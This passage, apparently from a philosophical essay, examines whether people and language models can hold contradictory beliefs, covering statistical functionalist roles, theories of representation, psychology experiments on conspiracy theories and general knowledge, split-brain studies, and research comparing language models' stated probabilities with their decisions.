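Lewis already allowed for probabilities in his platitudes. He suggested that a person in a certain combination of mental states who receives a certain stimulus "tends with so-and-so probability" to respond in a certain way. But Ruth would not fit a platitude that gives a fixed probability. If people who believe p and want to go north typically follow the railway 88 per cent of the time, she may do so less often because she also believes not-p. One could add a platitude about people who believe both, but Lewis wants only platitudes that are common knowledge, and what such people do at railways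 is not. A statistical role avoids this problem because it specifies how much a belief changes the probability rather than the probability itself.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Let a be 1 if Ruth's belief that p is active and 0 if it is not, and let b do the same for her belief that not-p. Suppose that

log-odds of following the railway = 2a − 2b

The odds are the probability that she follows the railway divided by the probability that she does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. To get the probability back, one calculates

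Pr(she follows the railway) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

This gives four cases:

| Active beliefs | Log-odds | Probability of following the railway |
|---|---|---|
| p only | 2 | 0.88 |
| not-p only | −2 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |

The belief that p raises the probability that Ruth follows the railway from 0.5 to 0.88 if she does not also believe not-p, and from 0.12 to 0.5 if she does. It therefore plays its statistical role whether or not she has the contradictory belief. Likewise, the belief that not-p lowers that probability whether or not she believes p. On any given walk, Ruth does what only one of the two favours, but they can both be beliefs because both affected how likely she was to follow the railway.

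The two effects need not cancel exactly. If the belief that not-p subtracted 3 instead of 2, the log-odds with both beliefs would be −1, and Ruth would follow the railway about 27 per cent of the time. The effects also need not be additive. Having both beliefs might make her consult a map every time, so that she never set off along the railway without checking. The belief that p would then no longer make her more likely to set off without checking, and a functionalist would have to look for its statistical role in her other behaviour. Psychologists would have to find out whether real beliefs combine as they do in the table.

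### Telling apart both, neither and a split

Now suppose that Ruth is divided in the way that Lewis thought he was. Half of her walks begin at the station, where only the belief that p is active, and half begin in the town, where only the belief that not-p is active. Over all her walks, she follows the railway half the time:

(0.88 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.5

An observer who recorded only this average could not tell whether she was divided, had both beliefs active on every walk, or had no belief about the railway.

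An observer could detect the division by recording where each walk began. A divided Ruth would follow the railway on about 18 of 20 walks from the station and about 2 of 20 from the town. If both beliefs were always active, she would follow it on about 10 of 20 walks from each place. This method works only if the observer compares the right circumstances, since comparing sunny days with cloudy ones would still show an even split.

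Varying her surroundings would not distinguish having both beliefs from having neither, because the probability is 0.5 everywhere in both cases. If the observer records only whether she follows the railway, the way to tell them apart is to remove or alter one of the states inside her. The last column below gives the results of removing the belief that p, if she has it:

| Ruth's beliefs | From the station | From the town | Average | Average without the belief that p |
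|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, always active | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One in each place | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

Researchers can alter a language model's internal states directly, but nobody can delete a single belief from a person's brain. The nearest alternative is to discredit the belief's source. If Ruth believes p because of an old map, a friend could show her that the map is of another town. Ruth should then follow the railway much less often if she has both beliefs, whereas someone who had never used the map should carry on as before. This is less precise than deletion, because the news might also make Ruth think harder about the railway in general.

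### Information that need not be certain

Functionalists can loosen their requirements on the causes of a belief as well as on its effects. The American philosopher Fred Dretske explained what a state represents partly by the information it carries about the world. Goldstein and Levinstein describe his view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* as holding that a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p given that state is 1 when certain background conditions hold.

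Let B be a state that carries the information that p, and B′ a state that carries the information that not-p. On Dretske's definition, B never occurs when p is false and B′ never occurs when p is true. Therefore

Pr(B and B′) = Pr(p and B and B′) + Pr(not-p and B and B′) = 0 + 0 = 0

So nobody could be in both states while these conditions held. Dretske did not mean to rule out false beliefs, however. On his theory, a state represents p if it carried the information that p when the person finished learning to use it, and it may occur later when p is false. Contradictory beliefs are then possible once the learning is over. But Ruth's beliefs about railways may never have been infallible, and it is hard to see why they would have had to be.

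Others require only that the state raise the probability of p. Suppose that 100 walkers are standing at 100 different railways, half of which run north-south. Among the 50 walkers whose railway runs north-south, 40 are in state B and 10 are in state B′. Among the other 50, 10 are in B and 40 are in B′. The probability of p is 0.5 overall, but it is 0.8 for a walker in B and 0.2 for a walker in B′. If being in one state makes a walker in either group no more or less likely to be in the other, then

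50 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 8

walkers in each group are in both, or 16 out of 100 altogether. Each state is a fairly reliable guide to its own railway, and yet 16 walkers have contradictory beliefs.

Raising the probability of p is too weak a condition to determine what a belief is about. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, consider a theory on which a belief has the content p if and only if it is positively correlated with p. This theory easily allows for false beliefs, and also for contradictory ones. But a belief about a railway may also correlate with which train windows get the evening sun, even though the belief is not about that.

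Goldstein and Levinstein cite the psychologist Marius Usher as requiring only a rise in probability, but his own summary of the theory, in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (2004), is stricter. There he holds that a state represents something only if that thing can cause the state and the state has more mutual information with it than with anything else. Mutual information measures how strongly two things are statistically related. To find out what a state represents, Usher compares how likely the state is given each of its possible causes.

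This comparison lets a state represent something even if it is usually wrong. Usher mentions a vulnerable animal that gives many false alarms. Suppose that one rustle in 100 comes from a predator, and that the animal takes fright at 95 per cent of predators and 20 per cent of harmless rustles. When it is frightened, the probability that there is a predator is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.05

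So about 95 per cent of its alarms are false. The alarm still represents predators, because a predator is much more likely to cause it than a harmless rustle is. A functionalist could say something similar about a belief that is often false, including one that contradicts another of the person's beliefs.

It is unclear how far this extends to ordinary beliefs. Usher set out the theory in *A statistical referential theory of content* (2001), which is about simple concepts and the classes of objects they represent. The absence of a north-south railway is not an object, and it is hard to say what class of objects the belief that not-p would represent. If Ruth learned about the railway from a map, her belief may also be related more closely to what the map shows than to the railway itself. Usher's theory therefore gives more support to the claim that a mental state can have content without being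 infallible than to the claim that statistics alone determine the content of Ruth's beliefs.

### Does this make belief too easy to have?

Many things that are not beliefs make people more likely to act as if p. Suppose Ruth has a sore ankle, and the path beside the railway is flat. Her ankle makes her more likely to follow the railway, but it is not a belief that the railway runs north-south.

We can distinguish the effects of Ruth's sore ankle from those of her belief that the railway runs north-south by changing what she wants. If she wants to go east, the belief makes her more likely to leave the railway, while the ankle still makes her more likely to stay on the flat path. A single action is therefore not enough to define a belief, whose statistical role has to include what it does in combination with many different desires, as well as its causes and its effects on inference, speech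 and surprise.

Functionalists also face the question of how large the effect must be. A state that adds 0.01 to the log-odds raises the probability of following the railway only from 0.5 to 0.5025. If that were enough, even a very faint suspicion would count as a belief. Any exact minimum would be arbitrary, but so would an exact cutoff for most everyday words, and functionalists can accept borderline cases.

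Even a large effect may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a person who is 99.99 per cent confident that her ticket in a fair lottery will lose. Some philosophers think that she can reasonably treat this as an open question and not believe that it will lose. Yet she may believe that her son is at school, although she is less confident of that. If so, her confidence about the lottery could affect her bets more than many of her beliefs do, without being a belief. It seems to fall short of belief because she does not take the matter as settled. The belief that p should therefore make Ruth more likely to take p as settled when she plans her route, not merely more likely to bet on it.

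### Contradictory beliefs or a degree of belief of 0.5?

Someone who follows the railway half the time might be unsure which way it runs. If so, it would be better to say that her degree of belief in p is 0.5 than that she believes both p and not-p.

This objection is more serious because the example adds log-odds, which is also the right way to combine independent pieces of evidence. Suppose Ruth begins with a degree of belief of 0.5 in p, then finds a map that is 7.4 times as likely to exist if p is true as if p is false. This adds about 2 to her log-odds. If a passer-by then gives her equally strong evidence against p, her log-odds return to 0. She now has conflicting evidence and no opinion, but the formula for her behaviour is the same as if she had contradictory beliefs.

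Bets can help to distinguish the two cases. On a standard account, a person's degree of belief in p is the most she would pay for a bet that pays 1 dollar if p is true and nothing if it is false. If Ruth is undecided, she should pay at most 50 cents for a bet on p, and at most 50 cents for a bet on not-p. Suppose a friend offers her the first bet for 90 cents on Monday and the second for 90 cents on Tuesday. If she is undecided, she should refuse both. If she has contradictory beliefs and relies on either one with equal probability each day, there is a chance of

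0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

that she buys both. She will then have paid 1.80 dollars for a certain return of 1 dollar.

Buying both bets would show that Ruth was not steadily undecided, but she might have changed her mind overnight. A better test uses conclusions that do not conflict with each other. Suppose she thinks that if the railway runs north-south, the next station is due north, and that if it does not, no express trains use it. If she believes both that the railway runs north-south and that it does not, she may draw both conclusions and rely on them in planning the same journey. If she is undecided, she has no reason to draw either. If she keeps changing her mind, she should tend to give up one conclusion when she adopts the other. This test can also help distinguish having both beliefs from having neither, without removing anything from her mind.

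The objection therefore succeeds against any theory based only on how often a person acts as if p. It is weaker against a theory that assigns a statistical role to each of a belief's many effects, because doubt and contradictory beliefs can produce the same average behavior in one kind of choice but differ in their other effects.

### Is consistency something beliefs ought to have?

Another objection is that a statistical role leaves out the fact that Ruth *should not* have contradictory beliefs. Two magnets can pull a compass needle in opposite directions without either being at fault, but there is something wrong with believing both p and not-p, and how likely each belief is to have certain effects doesn't explain what is wrong.

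Normativists hold that belief necessarily involves a standard of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Nick Zangwill, who argues that it is part of the essence of belief that someone who believes p, and believes that p implies q, *should* believe q, whereas the functionalist claims only that she typically will believe q.

Smithies and colleagues, who deny that believers must be even minimally rational, still accept that anyone who has beliefs *ought* to hold them rationally. A ban on contradictory beliefs can likewise take a normative form:

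(c) If someone believes p, she ought not to believe not-p.

Unlike (a), this principle does not make contradictory beliefs impossible, and it would be pointless if they were. A functionalist can therefore define belief by its statistical role and accept (c) as a standard for anyone who has beliefs.

It is harder to explain where this standard comes from. On some theories it comes from evolution, and a false representation is a malfunction of a system that evolved to represent things correctly. Usher rejects this because he thinks brains are noisy and misrepresentation is part of how they normally work. Even so, one of Ruth's two beliefs must be false whichever way the railway runs, so anyone who thinks beliefs ought to be true has a reason to accept (c). But statistics cannot show that beliefs ought to be true, just as they cannot show that Ruth ought to walk north.

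Functionalists can still include something close to the normativists' standard in the causal role of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Grace Helton and Carolina Flores argue that a believer must have the capacity to update her beliefs rationally. A capacity has causes and effects, so it can be part of a causal role. Ruth's state would then be the belief that p only if she could give it up in response to good evidence, which might include noticing that she also believes not-p. This explains why there is a point in telling her that she ought to give it up, but it does not explain why she ought to.

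### In between believing and not believing

On Schwitzgebel's account, Ruth would not definitely have contradictory beliefs. He thinks that believing p involves many dispositions, including what a person says, feels, infers and does. If Ruth has some of these dispositions but lacks others, it may be indeterminate whether she believes p. For this reason, he says that Juliet, his example of someone who sincerely affirms racial equality but often acts otherwise, is in between believing in it and not believing in it. Ruth would likewise be in between believing p and not believing p, and also in between believing not-p and not believing not-p.

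Smithies and colleagues attribute conflicting beliefs to Juliet, and they object that Schwitzgebel's view doesn't explain her arguments for racial equality. On a statistical account, one of her beliefs may mainly affect what she says in discussion, and the other how she judges the people she meets. She would then be more like the version of Ruth who relies on different beliefs in different places than the version whose two beliefs are always active.

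Some people are partway between believing something and not believing it. Stalnaker, developing an example of Dennett's, describes a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" before she has much idea what a doctor is. As she grows up, she gradually comes to understand and believe it, and at some stage it is best to say that she half believes it. Stalnaker's explanation is that she can then rule out some of the possible worlds in which her father is not a doctor, but not yet all of them.

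The child has no belief that conflicts with her father's being a doctor, but she needs to learn more to believe it fully. If Juliet has two conflicting beliefs, losing the prejudiced one would be enough for her to believe wholeheartedly in racial equality, without learning anything new about it. Calling both the child and Juliet "in between" hides this difference. But Juliet might not have two separate states. Her arguments and her snap judgements might come from a single tangle of habits and feelings, where removing any part would change the rest. In that case, Schwitzgebel's description would be more accurate than saying she has contradictory beliefs.

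## What do experiments on people show?

Someone who gives a psychologist contradictory answers may have misread a question, be unsure, rely on different beliefs at different moments, or have both beliefs active at once. Experiments can sometimes distinguish between these possibilities, but most record only answers to questions, so they are better evidence of how beliefs affect what people say than of how beliefs affect what people do.

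### Princess Diana, murdered and alive

The most cited result comes from *Dead and alive* (2012), in which Wood, Douglas and Sutton asked 137 psychology students at a British university to rate conspiracy theories from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Three of the theories were incompatible: that a rogue cell of the secret service killed Princess Diana, that business enemies of the Al-Fayed family killed her, and that she faked her own death.

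Students who gave one of these theories a high rating tended to give the others a high rating too, although one would expect them to reject the others. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.25 between the faked death and the business enemies, and 0.15 between the faked death and the rogue cell, though the second could easily have been chance. Those who favoured the rogue cell tended to reject the statement that Diana's death was an accident, so the students were not simply agreeing with everything.

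In a second study, 102 students rated the theory that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his house in 2011 and the theory that he was still alive. The ratings had a correlation of 0.21, which disappeared once Wood and colleagues controlled for how strongly each student suspected a cover-up. They concluded that people who distrust the authorities endorse several theories at once because each theory fits that distrust, even if it contradicts the others.

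If this is right, it is a problem for anyone who denies that people have contradictory beliefs. But hardly any of the students believed that Diana had faked her death; that theory got an average rating of 1.52 out of 7. Even students who didn't reject it outright gave the rogue-cell theory an average of only 3.47, below the midpoint. The ratings for bin Laden combined agreement with how plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering each theory seemed, and a person can consistently think two rival theories are worth considering.

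A correlation can also be positive when nobody accepts both theories. Here are invented ratings from ten people on a scale from 1 to 5:

| People | "Diana was murdered" | "Diana faked her own death" |
|---|---|---|
| Six who think it was an accident | 1 | 1 |
| Two who think she was murdered | 5 | 2 |
| Two who think she faked it | 2 | 5 |

The average rating for each theory is 2. To find the correlation, one multiplies each person's two distances from the average, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared distances for one theory (the sum is the same for both). The first six people are 1 below average on both theories, so they contribute 1 each. The other four contribute nothing, because one of their ratings is exactly average. This gives

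r = 6 / (6 × 1² + 2 × 3² + 2 × 0²) = 6 / 24 = 0.25

This correlation comes entirely from the six people who reject both theories. Among the four who reject the official story, the correlation is −1.

van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, found much the same pattern in real data. In four studies with 7,641 adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, they asked about 28 pairs of rival conspiracy theories, and also whether people believed the official story. The overall correlation was positive for every pair. Combining the studies gave these averages:

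| Group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 |
| People who believed the official story | 0.43 |
| People who rejected it | −0.13 |
| People who rejected it, when the theories disagreed about whether someone was dead or alive | −0.25 |

In the first British study, for instance, the 224 people who didn't think Diana's death was an accident gave an average of 3.68 out of 5 to the theory that the government had killed her, but only 1.31 to the theory that she had faked her death. Asking about the official story first might have influenced the other answers, so the fourth study asked about it last and found the same result.

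These findings suggest that most people in the original studies didn't hold contradictory beliefs, since someone who rejects both theories has no conflict to explain. However, van Prooijen and colleagues found a few people who accepted both. Among Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change, thinking that it doesn't exist also correlated clearly and positively (0.33) with thinking that it exists but humans don't cause it.

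### What people meant by agreeing

Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković (2019), in *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?*, asked people who agreed with contradictory conspiracy theories what they meant. They gave 252 Serbian students a four-point scale with no midpoint, so everyone had to lean towards agreeing or disagreeing. Almost half agreed with at least one pair of theories that the researchers classed as mutually exclusive. Most of these pairs were about where HIV was made, and 42 per cent of the students agreed with theories that named different locations. Only 2 per cent agreed both that the former Serbian president Slobodan Milošević was murdered in prison and that he faked his death there.

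The researchers then interviewed 26 of the students who had given conflicting answers. Some said they mainly cared that someone had made HIV deliberately, and didn't much care where. Others had treated the theories as possibilities. One said of a dead paramilitary leader that either someone had killed him or he had staged his death, and that both were possible. Everyone who had agreed both that a man was murdered and that he faked his death gave this second kind of explanation, except those who had answered carelessly. They believed that one or the other was true, which is consistent, but the questionnaire gave them no way to say so.

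This is the most direct evidence for denial from research on conspiracy theories. The interviewers first asked the students why they had given each answer, then pointed out the contradiction and asked how both claims could be true. A student who really had believed both might have thought of "either A or B" only after hearing about the contradiction, so that explanation is more convincing if the student gave it earlier.

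### Confidence that adds up to more than 1

The newest challenge to van Prooijen's conclusion comes from Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*. They agree that the correlations prove little, and propose to measure each person's inconsistency directly. They convert ratings into degrees of belief, with 0 for "strongly disagree" and 1 for "strongly agree". If two theories cannot both be true, a person's degrees of belief in them, a and b, should add up to no more than 1. If they add up to more, the person's incoherence score is

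I = (a + b − 1) / √2

This is the distance from the person's answers to the nearest coherent pair, and it can be at most about 0.71.

Miani and colleagues applied this measure to eight earlier studies with 8,590 participants, including all four by van Prooijen's group. They found that 58 per cent of people with a strong tendency to believe in conspiracies were incoherent about at least one pair, compared with 11 per cent of the rest. In their statistical model, the probability of incoherence was 3 per cent for the least conspiratorial people and 91 per cent for the most. Random answering would have produced less incoherence than they observed.

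But it takes much less to be incoherent in this sense than to hold contradictory beliefs. On a five-point scale, "agree" becomes 0.75 and the midpoint becomes 0.5. Someone who agrees that Diana was murdered and is undecided about whether Diana faked her death has a total of 1.25, and so counts as incoherent despite believing only one of the theories. If belief requires two-thirds confidence, someone who believes both theories must give each at least 0.67, for a total of at least 1.33. Miani and colleagues themselves report that, on average, fewer than 3 per cent of van Prooijen's participants accepted both theories in a pair.

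They also ran a new experiment with 469 Americans, who read invented stories set in Europe. In one story, an eight-year-old girl vanished from ski school and came home three days later. Some participants rated two rival conspiracy theories, such as that her father had secretly held her to misuse public funds and that she had escaped from forced child labour. Others rated a claim and its denial, such as that her father had held her and that he had not. Participants saw both statements on the screen together and gave each a probability from 0 to 100.

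For a statement and its denial, the two numbers should add up to exactly 100. More conspiratorial people were more likely to break this rule, even when the story involved only an accident, such as a fall from a cliff. When both explanations were conspiracies, they were more likely to exceed 100 and tended to exceed it by more. Miani and colleagues attribute this to less attention to logic in general and a worldview that makes every conspiracy seem likely.

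A defender of statistical roles could welcome the second idea. General suspicion might raise a person's confidence in each conspiracy theory, even if neither theory fully guides what she thinks. Partition explains these answers less well, because people had both statements in front of them as they answered, so neither was kept out of mind. But people may also have been careless with the numbers. And when one statement directly denies the other, someone who gives 40 to each is as incoherent as someone who gives 60 to each, though the person who gives 40 seems to believe neither.

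Researchers could learn more by asking people whether bin Laden is both dead and alive, a question that Miani and colleagues take from an earlier critic of this research. Someone who accepted each claim separately but rejected the conjunction would have two beliefs that she does not put together, as Lewis described. Pointing out a conflict does not seem to be enough to remove it. In experiments by Marija Petrović and Iris Žeželj, which Miani and colleagues summarize, neither training people to spot inconsistencies nor confronting them with their own made them endorse fewer incompatible claims. Most participants explained the conflict away, which may mean either that they never had contradictory beliefs or that they were good at defending them.

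### Do whales have hair?

Conspiracy theories are a poor place to look for contradictory beliefs, because people may be guessing, or expressing distrust. Sommer and Lombrozo (2025), in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, used ordinary general knowledge instead. They set three conditions for a genuine case:

1. The same person gives inconsistent answers, with no chance to learn anything in between.
2. The answers express beliefs, not guesses.
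3. The person acknowledges that the inconsistency is in what she thought, not just in how she understood the questions.

In their first experiment, 500 American adults each answered one of four sets of three questions. One set was:

1. Do whales have hair?
2. Are whales mammals?
3. Do all mammals have hair?

Half of the participants answered in this order, which gave no hint of the connection until they had answered the earlier questions. The rest answered in reverse order, so they had just thought about mammals when they came to whales. Anyone could answer "I don't know", and the researchers never counted a set with that answer as inconsistent.

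In the unhelpful order, 20.5 per cent of people gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8 per cent in the helpful order. The researchers then showed everyone their answers together and offered a chance to change them. People with inconsistent answers were much more likely to want to make changes than people with consistent ones. About 70 per cent of all those who made changes chose to change an answer that had caused an inconsistency.

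Perhaps these people had only misunderstood a question. To check, the second experiment gave 274 people one set of the first kind and another in which the wording itself was misleading: do all ducks lay eggs, do male ducks lay eggs, and are male ducks ducks? Someone who says yes, no and yes probably took the first question to be about species of duck, so her beliefs are consistent. The results were as follows:

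| | Sets like the whale questions | Sets like the duck questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gave inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Of these, blamed their own answers | 42% | 8% |
| Of these, blamed their reading of the question | 56% | 87% |

About 8 per cent of the participants gave inconsistent answers, wanted to revise them, and said that their original answer was wrong, not that they had misread the question. Sommer and Lombrozo regard this as a very cautious estimate. It is the best evidence in these studies against the view that people never have inconsistent beliefs. But for more than half of the inconsistent answers about whales and similar topics, people blamed the question, so those answers may not reflect inconsistent beliefs.

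Sommer and Lombrozo argue that inconsistency needs no special explanation. Nobody can check all of their beliefs against one another, so beliefs stay inconsistent until something brings them to mind together. This explanation doesn't require wishful thinking or a divided mind, and the whale questions involve nothing that people are likely to want to believe.

They raise a dilemma for theories of fragmentation. If the mind divides beliefs by topic, then beliefs about whales, mammals and hair should be in the same fragment, and the inconsistency should not have survived. If every statement has its own fragment, then positing fragments adds nothing, as Norby had also complained. They admit that current theories of fragmentation may be too undeveloped to make a prediction about this case.

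Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't think that fragments of belief follow topics, so they could escape the dilemma if people learned in one place that whales are mammals and got the idea in another that whales are hairless. Their distinctive prediction is that even an irrelevant change of surroundings can change an answer. This experiment didn't test that, because it changed only the order of relevant questions. One could test it by asking people about mammals in one room and about whales in another. For now, the result slightly favours the undivided view, because it fits a single store of beliefs, only a few of which come to mind at a time, without further assumptions about groups of beliefs.

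Even the 8 per cent may include people who did not hold contradictory beliefs. Some may never have thought about whether whales have hair, and may have answered no because they pictured a smooth grey back. They would then have formed the belief only when asked. Sommer and Lombrozo reply that a tendency to give that answer still counts as a kind of belief. Some people may also have changed their minds about whales when they reached the third question, before the researchers offered them a chance to revise their answers.

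In the first experiment, which used different people, 8 per cent of those who got the questions in the helpful order were still inconsistent. With the whale questions, such a person says that all mammals have hair and that whales are mammals, and then denies that whales have hair. If she was paying attention, she had all three beliefs in mind within a minute or so, which neither partition nor a slow search of memory easily explains, but she may just have answered carelessly.

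### The Earth goes around the Sun

Scientific education might leave people with contradictory beliefs of a different sort. Children tend to think that the Sun moves around the Earth, and later learn that it doesn't. In 2012, the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 university students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. The statements covered ten subjects, including evolution, germs and fractions. Science and early intuition agree on some of them, such as "The Moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on others, such as "The Earth revolves around the Sun".

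The students were slower and less accurate when science and intuition conflicted. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that scientific theories suppress earlier ideas without replacing them. In a 2016 follow-up, Shtulman and Kelsey Harrington found a similar delay in older adults, who had known the science for decades. Shtulman also wrote *Conflicted: How Contradictory Beliefs Drive Thinking and Learning*.

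If the childish idea were in a fragment that was not in use, it should not have slowed anyone down. The delay suggests that both states were active and competing, as they might be in an undivided mind. It also fits a statistical role, because the childish idea makes a wrong answer more likely without usually producing one. The experiment doesn't show whether the childish idea is still a *belief*. A student who has just watched the Sun rise may associate the Sun with movement, and this could delay her answer as an alief would, though she would never rely on it to plan a space flight. To count as a belief that the Sun goes around the Earth, the state would have to combine with what she wants and guide her choices, and pressing a button quickly does not test this.

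Other studies of old and new ideas look at how people explain things instead of how fast they respond. Sommer and Lombrozo mention a study by Cristine Legare and Susan Gelman in which the same person might explain illness by both microbes and witchcraft. They point out that this need not be inconsistent. People may use one explanation for some illnesses and the other for the rest, or combine them, for example by thinking that a witch arranged for someone to catch the germ. Until researchers rule this out, the case for denying that these people have contradictory beliefs is at least as strong as it is for the Serbian students who agreed with two theories about HIV.

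### Two hands and two hemispheres

Surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues tested people who had undergone this operation. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech.

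In the classic experiment, a patient looks at a dot while a picture of, say, a spoon appears briefly to the left of it, so that only the right hemisphere receives the picture. When asked what she saw, she says she saw nothing. But her left hand, feeling among objects behind a screen, picks out a spoon.

This looks like partition with a visible boundary. The cut determines which information reaches speech and which reaches the left hand, so a theorist need not infer the boundary from the behaviour it is meant to explain, and Norby's charge of triviality does not apply. It is less clear that the patient has *contradictory* beliefs. If "I saw nothing" means only that she is aware of no picture, then one hemisphere has information that the other lacks, much as Jack could name his neighbour's apartment but not the neighbour in 23-H. Her beliefs contradict each other only if she also believes that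 there was no picture. The hand's choice would be better evidence of belief if it varied with what she wanted, for example if she picked the spoon when that would win a prize and avoided it when it would lose one.

Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a stranger case in the 1970s. They showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to choose matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left a shovel. When asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He seemed sincere, but he had more likely chosen the shovel because of the snow. A person's own explanation of an action is therefore weak evidence about which belief caused it, which is also a problem for the Serbian interviews.

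In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reopened the question of how divided split-brain patients are. They tested two patients, who could report whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their field of vision. They could do this with either hand or by speaking, but they could not tell whether a picture on the left matched one on the right. Pinto's group concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious person. Gazzaniga, Lukas Volz and others replied that one hemisphere may pick up cues from the other's movements, so good answers from both hands need not come from one mind. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter holds that a split-brain patient has two minds but is one person.

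The outcome affects how to classify the cases. If each hemisphere is a separate believer, a conflict between speech and hand is a disagreement between the two, and neither need have contradictory beliefs. This would be a form of denial. If there is one believer, whose information reaches some actions and not others, partition is the better description. Pinto's results, if they are not due to cues, suggest a partition with an uneven boundary. The location of a picture is available to speech and to both hands, while the details needed to compare two pictures stay in the hemisphere that received them. An access table can easily describe this, since it does not require the mind to divide along a single line.

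## How consistent are language models' answers and actions?

A person asked the same question twice may repeat her first answer because she remembers it. Earlier conversations don't affect a language model's answer unless they are in its input, so researchers can ask the model the same question hundreds of times. The model calculates how likely each word or part of a word is to come next in the text. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The program usually picks at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

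A single pair of contradictory answers is therefore weak evidence of anything. If a model answers a question with "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise, the probability that two runs disagree is

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

Researchers have to look for patterns across many answers, and those who looked for different patterns have come to quite different conclusions.

### One hidden degree of belief

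The most favourable results come from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models cases in which some yes-or-no question was open, and took 500 cases from each of three domains:

- **Medicine:** does this patient have chronic kidney disease? The model sees the patient's age, weight, medical history and so on, from an American health survey.
- **A game:** is this player a werewolf? In Werewolf, players with secret roles try to work out which of them are werewolves, and the model reads the transcript so far.
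- **Social science:** did people in a survey experiment give higher answers on average under condition A than under condition B?

For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 kinds of output. Three are reports of how likely a "yes" is: a number, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. The other 13 are decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision prompt gives no further guidance, and the other 12 express four standards in three ways each:

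| Act if the probability is at least | Bet that should lead to the same choice | Cost of missing a real case |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | 2 times that of a false alarm |
| 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | 4 times |
| 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | 9 times |
| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | 19 times |

The entries in each row match because a bet that wins r points or loses 1 is worth taking, on average, if the probability z of winning satisfies

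rz − (1 − z) > 0, that is, z > 1 / (r + 1)

Smolin and Wilder's hypothesis is that for each case there is one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the answer is yes, and that all 16 outputs depend on it. For each decision prompt j they assume that

log-odds of choosing "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log-odds of z)

Each prompt has its own αⱼ and βⱼ, which are the same for every case. Since βⱼ must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely, so its statistical role is like that of Ruth's beliefs at the railway. Suppose one of the screening prompts has an α of 2.77 and a β of 2. The model then recommends screening with probability 0.16 when z is 0.1, 0.5 when z is 0.2, and 0.75 when z is 0.3. A larger β would make the change around 0.2 more abrupt. When the prompt asks for a probability, the formula assumes that the model's reports scatter around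 z itself.

Nobody can observe z, so Smolin and Wilder inferred it from the outputs. They estimated the α's and β's on most of the cases and held out a fifth. For each held-out case, they inferred z from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports. If a model's decisions had been unrelated to its reports, the predictions would have been no better than chance.

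They scored these predictions mainly by concordance. If each patient the model chose to screen is paired with each patient it did not, concordance is the proportion of pairs in which the prediction ranks the screened patient higher. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Highly capable models scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and the hidden number accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their outputs. Less capable models scored much lower. The nine models were Gemma 3 in three sizes (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra.

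A belief should also guide kinds of decisions that we haven't yet seen the believer make. To test this, Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula from two of the three ways of expressing a standard and predicted choices on the third, such as bets. They also predicted choices in a domain they had left out. For the most capable models, the hidden number still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, but predictions for weaker models became much less accurate.

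*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also tests whether z contains everything about the patient's illness that went into a decision. If it does, then once we know z, learning the decision should not change our estimate of whether the patient is ill. Highly capable models came close to meeting this condition, with average violations below 5 per cent on Smolin and Wilder's scale. The best models also reported their hidden number well. A single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other outputs together.

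### Would two hidden numbers do better?

Smolin and Wilder also tried a version of their formula with two hidden numbers per case. It predicted outputs no better than the original for any of the nine models in any domain.

This is evidence against a partition in which one fragment guides a model's reports, another guides its decisions, and the two often disagree about which patients are ill. If the models were divided in this way, a second number should have improved the predictions, but it did not. The result holds even for the weaker models, whose outputs look more like one weak opinion with a lot of noise than like two stable opinions.

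But a single number would also be enough if two fragments always differed by the same amount. Let L be the log-odds of z, and suppose that any mention of a bet activates a fragment whose log-odds are 1 lower. The log-odds of accepting the bet are then

α + β(L − 1) = (α − β) + βL

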